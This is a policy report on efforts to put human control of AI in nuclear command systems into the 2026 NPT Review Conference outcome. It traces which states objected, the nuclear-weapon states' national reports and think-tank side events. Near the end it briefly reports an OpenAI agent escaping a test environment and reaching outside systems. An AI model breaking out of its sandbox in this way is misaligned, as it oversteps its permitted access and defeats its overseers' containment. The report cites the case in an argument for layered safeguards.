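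Many states supported the zero draft's wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted Viet to add that nuclear-weapon states must always keep effective human control over decisions on nuclear use. Their request points to a weakness in the phrase human control "over nuclear weapons", which can mean guarding them against theft or an unauthorised launch, as every nuclear-armed state already claims to do. Other states thought the draft contained too little about AI in NC3, and Viet responded in his first revision, as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reported.

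The phrase was closest to Britain's promise of June 2022 that human political control would be "maintained at all times". Viet asked for less than France, Britain and the United States had promised in 2022, because he did not mention the actions that inform and execute a decision. The sentence would have added no new commitment for those three states.

Viet removed the language on human control four days after issuing his second revision. Hassan Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) compared the second and third revisions on the day the third came out, and found that Viet had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45. In the same round Viet removed references to New START, the expired US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons, and a list of steps such as keeping nuclear forces at the lowest feasible level of alert. He no longer urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear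 war, and asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". Because Viet cut so much else, the removal of human control does not by itself prove that a government had singled it out. But he did write a replacement, which mentioned "benefits" as well as risks and so addressed the P3's complaint about resolution 80/23.

### Who objected

Tariq Rauf (2026) wrote in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in the earlier drafts, and had insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Rauf is a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency who has served on several national delegations to NPT meetings. Sethi and Samudra (2026) reported in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. They listed the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia,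 Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that had endorsed some version of it. Cambodia had stressed that no state could delegate a decision on nuclear use to an automated system.

Neither account quotes a Russian statement on the point, and Rauf is slightly wrong about the chronology, because the AI language disappeared in the second-to-last draft, not the last. The public record cannot settle the question because the talks were private on the crucial days. Elbahtimy (2026) explained in *The Clock Ticks Down* that Viet closed the talks on Tuesday 19 May, ending broadcasts and excluding non-governmental observers and international organisations. The AI language was still in the text on Sunday 17 May and had gone by Thursday 21 May.

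Russia's earlier behaviour makes the accounts believable. According to Sullivan, it had resisted similar language before the Lima meeting. It had also voted against resolution 80/23. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, which the Arms Control Association quotes, Russia called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint". It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Russia could therefore promise human control in its own policy and still refuse to sign a text about it in New York.

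It is less certain that Russia was the only obstacle. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the five nuclear-weapon states "worked together" to strip out specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, but their examples did not include human control. Sethi and Samudra concluded that the nuclear-armed states wanted to keep human control as a bargaining chip. Their evidence does not support this, as they name only one objector, and the United States and France affirmed the principle in reports to the same conference. However, no nuclear-weapon state appears on their list of supporters. On the last day the American delegate said his government had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, which did not mention human control, so the United States evidently did not think the phrase worth holding out for.

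### The dispute over Iran

The conference failed for another reason, a dispute over Iran. Paragraph 15 of the final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping this language. Iran refused to be named, and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided that there was no consensus and did not put the document to the conference. He said that no single state had blocked it, but the American delegate blamed Iran. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, after 2015 and 2022.

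The human-control sentence was therefore already absent from the text when the conference failed. Even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute on 22 May, delegates would have adopted a text without it.

### What the nuclear-weapon states reported

NPT members also write national reports on how they carry out the treaty, and can submit them without other states' agreement. Three of the five nuclear-weapon states addressed human control in theirs.

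The United States promised to retain a human "in the loop", "in all cases", for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration kept the central words of Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", which had preceded "informing and executing". Without the word "critical", officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it minor, but they could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough because the promise no longer covers "all actions". The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and the change may only have been meant to shorten the sentence.

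Russia's report states that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to an unofficial machine translation quoted by the association, and that the highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes a longer extract, which claims that this approach remains "an immutable constant" as technology advances. Of the Russian statements the association lists, this is the only one specifically about nuclear weapons. It does not use the phrase "human control", at least in translation, and is hard to hold Russia to, because a role can be decisive without covering every step and the report does not specify which decisions it covers. A system that passed on launch orders semi-automatically would probably be compatible with it.

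France referred to the P3 commitment of 2022 in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, but made no new promise. The association quotes no comparable passage from a British or Chinese report.

Russia's report is the most revealing of the three because, in the same month, its government assured the other parties that human judgment was decisive and reportedly told them that a shared sentence saying so was unnecessary. The disagreement was over accepting a common standard, so further research on the dangers of AI would have done little to resolve it.

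### SIPRI and the ELN in New York

Both institutes had prepared for the conference. In February, SIPRI published a survey by Lora Saalman of how far China, India and the United States had brought AI into their nuclear postures. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026) summarises her finding that China and India had released little official information about their nuclear command systems. The ELN had attended all three preparatory meetings. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Saltini spoke at an event on AI and nuclear decision-making opened by Susanne Riegraf, a senior German disarmament official, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* by IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The European Leadership Network's *Strengthening the NPT* reports that the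 network held two side events at the 2025 meeting and helped with "informal diplomacy".

The European Leadership Network (2026) announced two side events in New York, neither billed as a case for a joint pledge on human control. One, with Norway, was on the nuclear test-ban treaty. The other was on NURIST, a prototype machine-learning tool, funded by the German foreign ministry, that simulates how measures to reduce nuclear risk would affect an escalating crisis. The network was now promoting AI as an aid to risk reduction. In a commentary, *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, it had also asked the conference to discuss civilian as well as military uses of new technology.

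SIPRI was closer to the negotiation. It reports that Vladislav Chernavskikh, co-author of its June 2025 paper, spoke on 6 May at "Beyond 'human in the loop'", an event organised by the Austrian, Mexican and Indonesian missions. The title matches an argument SIPRI's researchers had made in March 2025. Viet issued his zero draft the same day, so the event cannot have been the source of its sentence on human control. It could have influenced the stronger language on AI that Viet added the following week, when several states pressed for it. But all three governments had sponsored resolution 80/23 the year before, so Chernavskikh shared their view but was probably not the source of it.

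The word "entanglement" in the zero draft is more likely to reflect SIPRI's influence. Chernavskikh and Palayer based their argument on entanglement, and a sentence on it would have taken the NPT beyond the nuclear decision itself. But nuclear strategists had used the term for years before them, and Viet had other advisers. The UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, and its disarmament office had organised a briefing on AI and nuclear weapons for the conference. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) dates the briefing to 10 February. Switzerland, which supported the human-control language, sponsored the briefing series. In any case, Viet dropped the reference to entanglement along with the rest.

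SIPRI and the German foreign ministry also held an event on 7 May about opportunities at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, including ways to support de-escalation. The word "benefits" appeared in the draft two weeks later, but the P3 had been asking for it since at least the 2025 vote.

One proposal on procedure came closer to success. Viet's third revision would have given each nuclear-weapon state a session at future review conferences to answer questions on its national report, with the UN's disarmament office collecting the questions in advance. Other governments could have asked the United States what "in all cases" means, or Russia what counts as a decisive role. SIPRI had co-organised an event on transparency in the review process on 1 May, and Saltini had wanted the P5 to set out their plans for AI in these reports. Many states had long argued for such scrutiny on general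 grounds, so neither institute can claim credit for the idea. Rauf reported that the last draft moved the discussions from open to private sessions. On the final afternoon, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately. Japan agreed, but Russia and China did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the proposal lapsed.

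### The Firebreaks project

The ELN's current work starts from the view that pledges are not enough. Its *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California. The partners call the "human in the loop" principle a necessary step that cannot prevent every kind of accident. They plan to draw up a menu of specific safeguards, test it for the United States in tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. The ELN will contribute mainly to the last stage, using its European contacts. The Carnegie Corporation funds the ELN's part.

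In a speech at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026, Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, said AI used in early warning should stay physically disconnected from launch authority, much as SIPRI's researchers had recommended in 2020. He opposed using AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans. He repeated the association's 2020 request for "tripwires" that stop a command system from escalating without human approval. He also proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts, an idea based on resolution 80/23.

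These measures would apply to the software in the earlier example of the six-minute decision. A ban on algorithms that select targets or responses would remove the single recommendation from the president's screen.

No delegation is on record as having proposed them at the conference. Flatoff and Kimball, reporting from New York for the Arms Control Association, pointed out when the drafts reflected ideas the association had promoted, such as new measures to restore confidence in the moratoriums on nuclear testing. They credited the AI wording only to "several states". Because the association readily notes such matches, its silence here is stronger evidence than a foreign ministry's would be.

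The European Leadership Network (ELN) kept to the same theme after the conference. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The ELN's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* accepts that the breach did not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command, but uses the case to argue that assurances about a model's behaviour are no substitute for layers of firebreaks that keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use.

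### The prohibition treaty's review conference

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York that autumn, and it ended on 4 December. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, they warned that AI and other new technologies in command, control, communication and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks" of nuclear weapons. They included early warning, which the Lima sentence leaves out.

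No nuclear-armed state was there to object to the declaration. Those attending were the 75 parties to the treaty, 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it, and 46 observers. The declaration therefore had a wide audience, but it does not bind any government that could carry it out.

Mexico took part in all three debates. Shortly before the prohibition treaty's parties met, Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, spoke about AI in nuclear weapon systems at the Nuclear Ban Forum, which Karim (2026) covered for Inter Press Service in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. Mexico and its partners got their language adopted in the two forums where the nuclear-armed states could not block it, but lost it in the third, where the five nuclear-weapon states had to agree.
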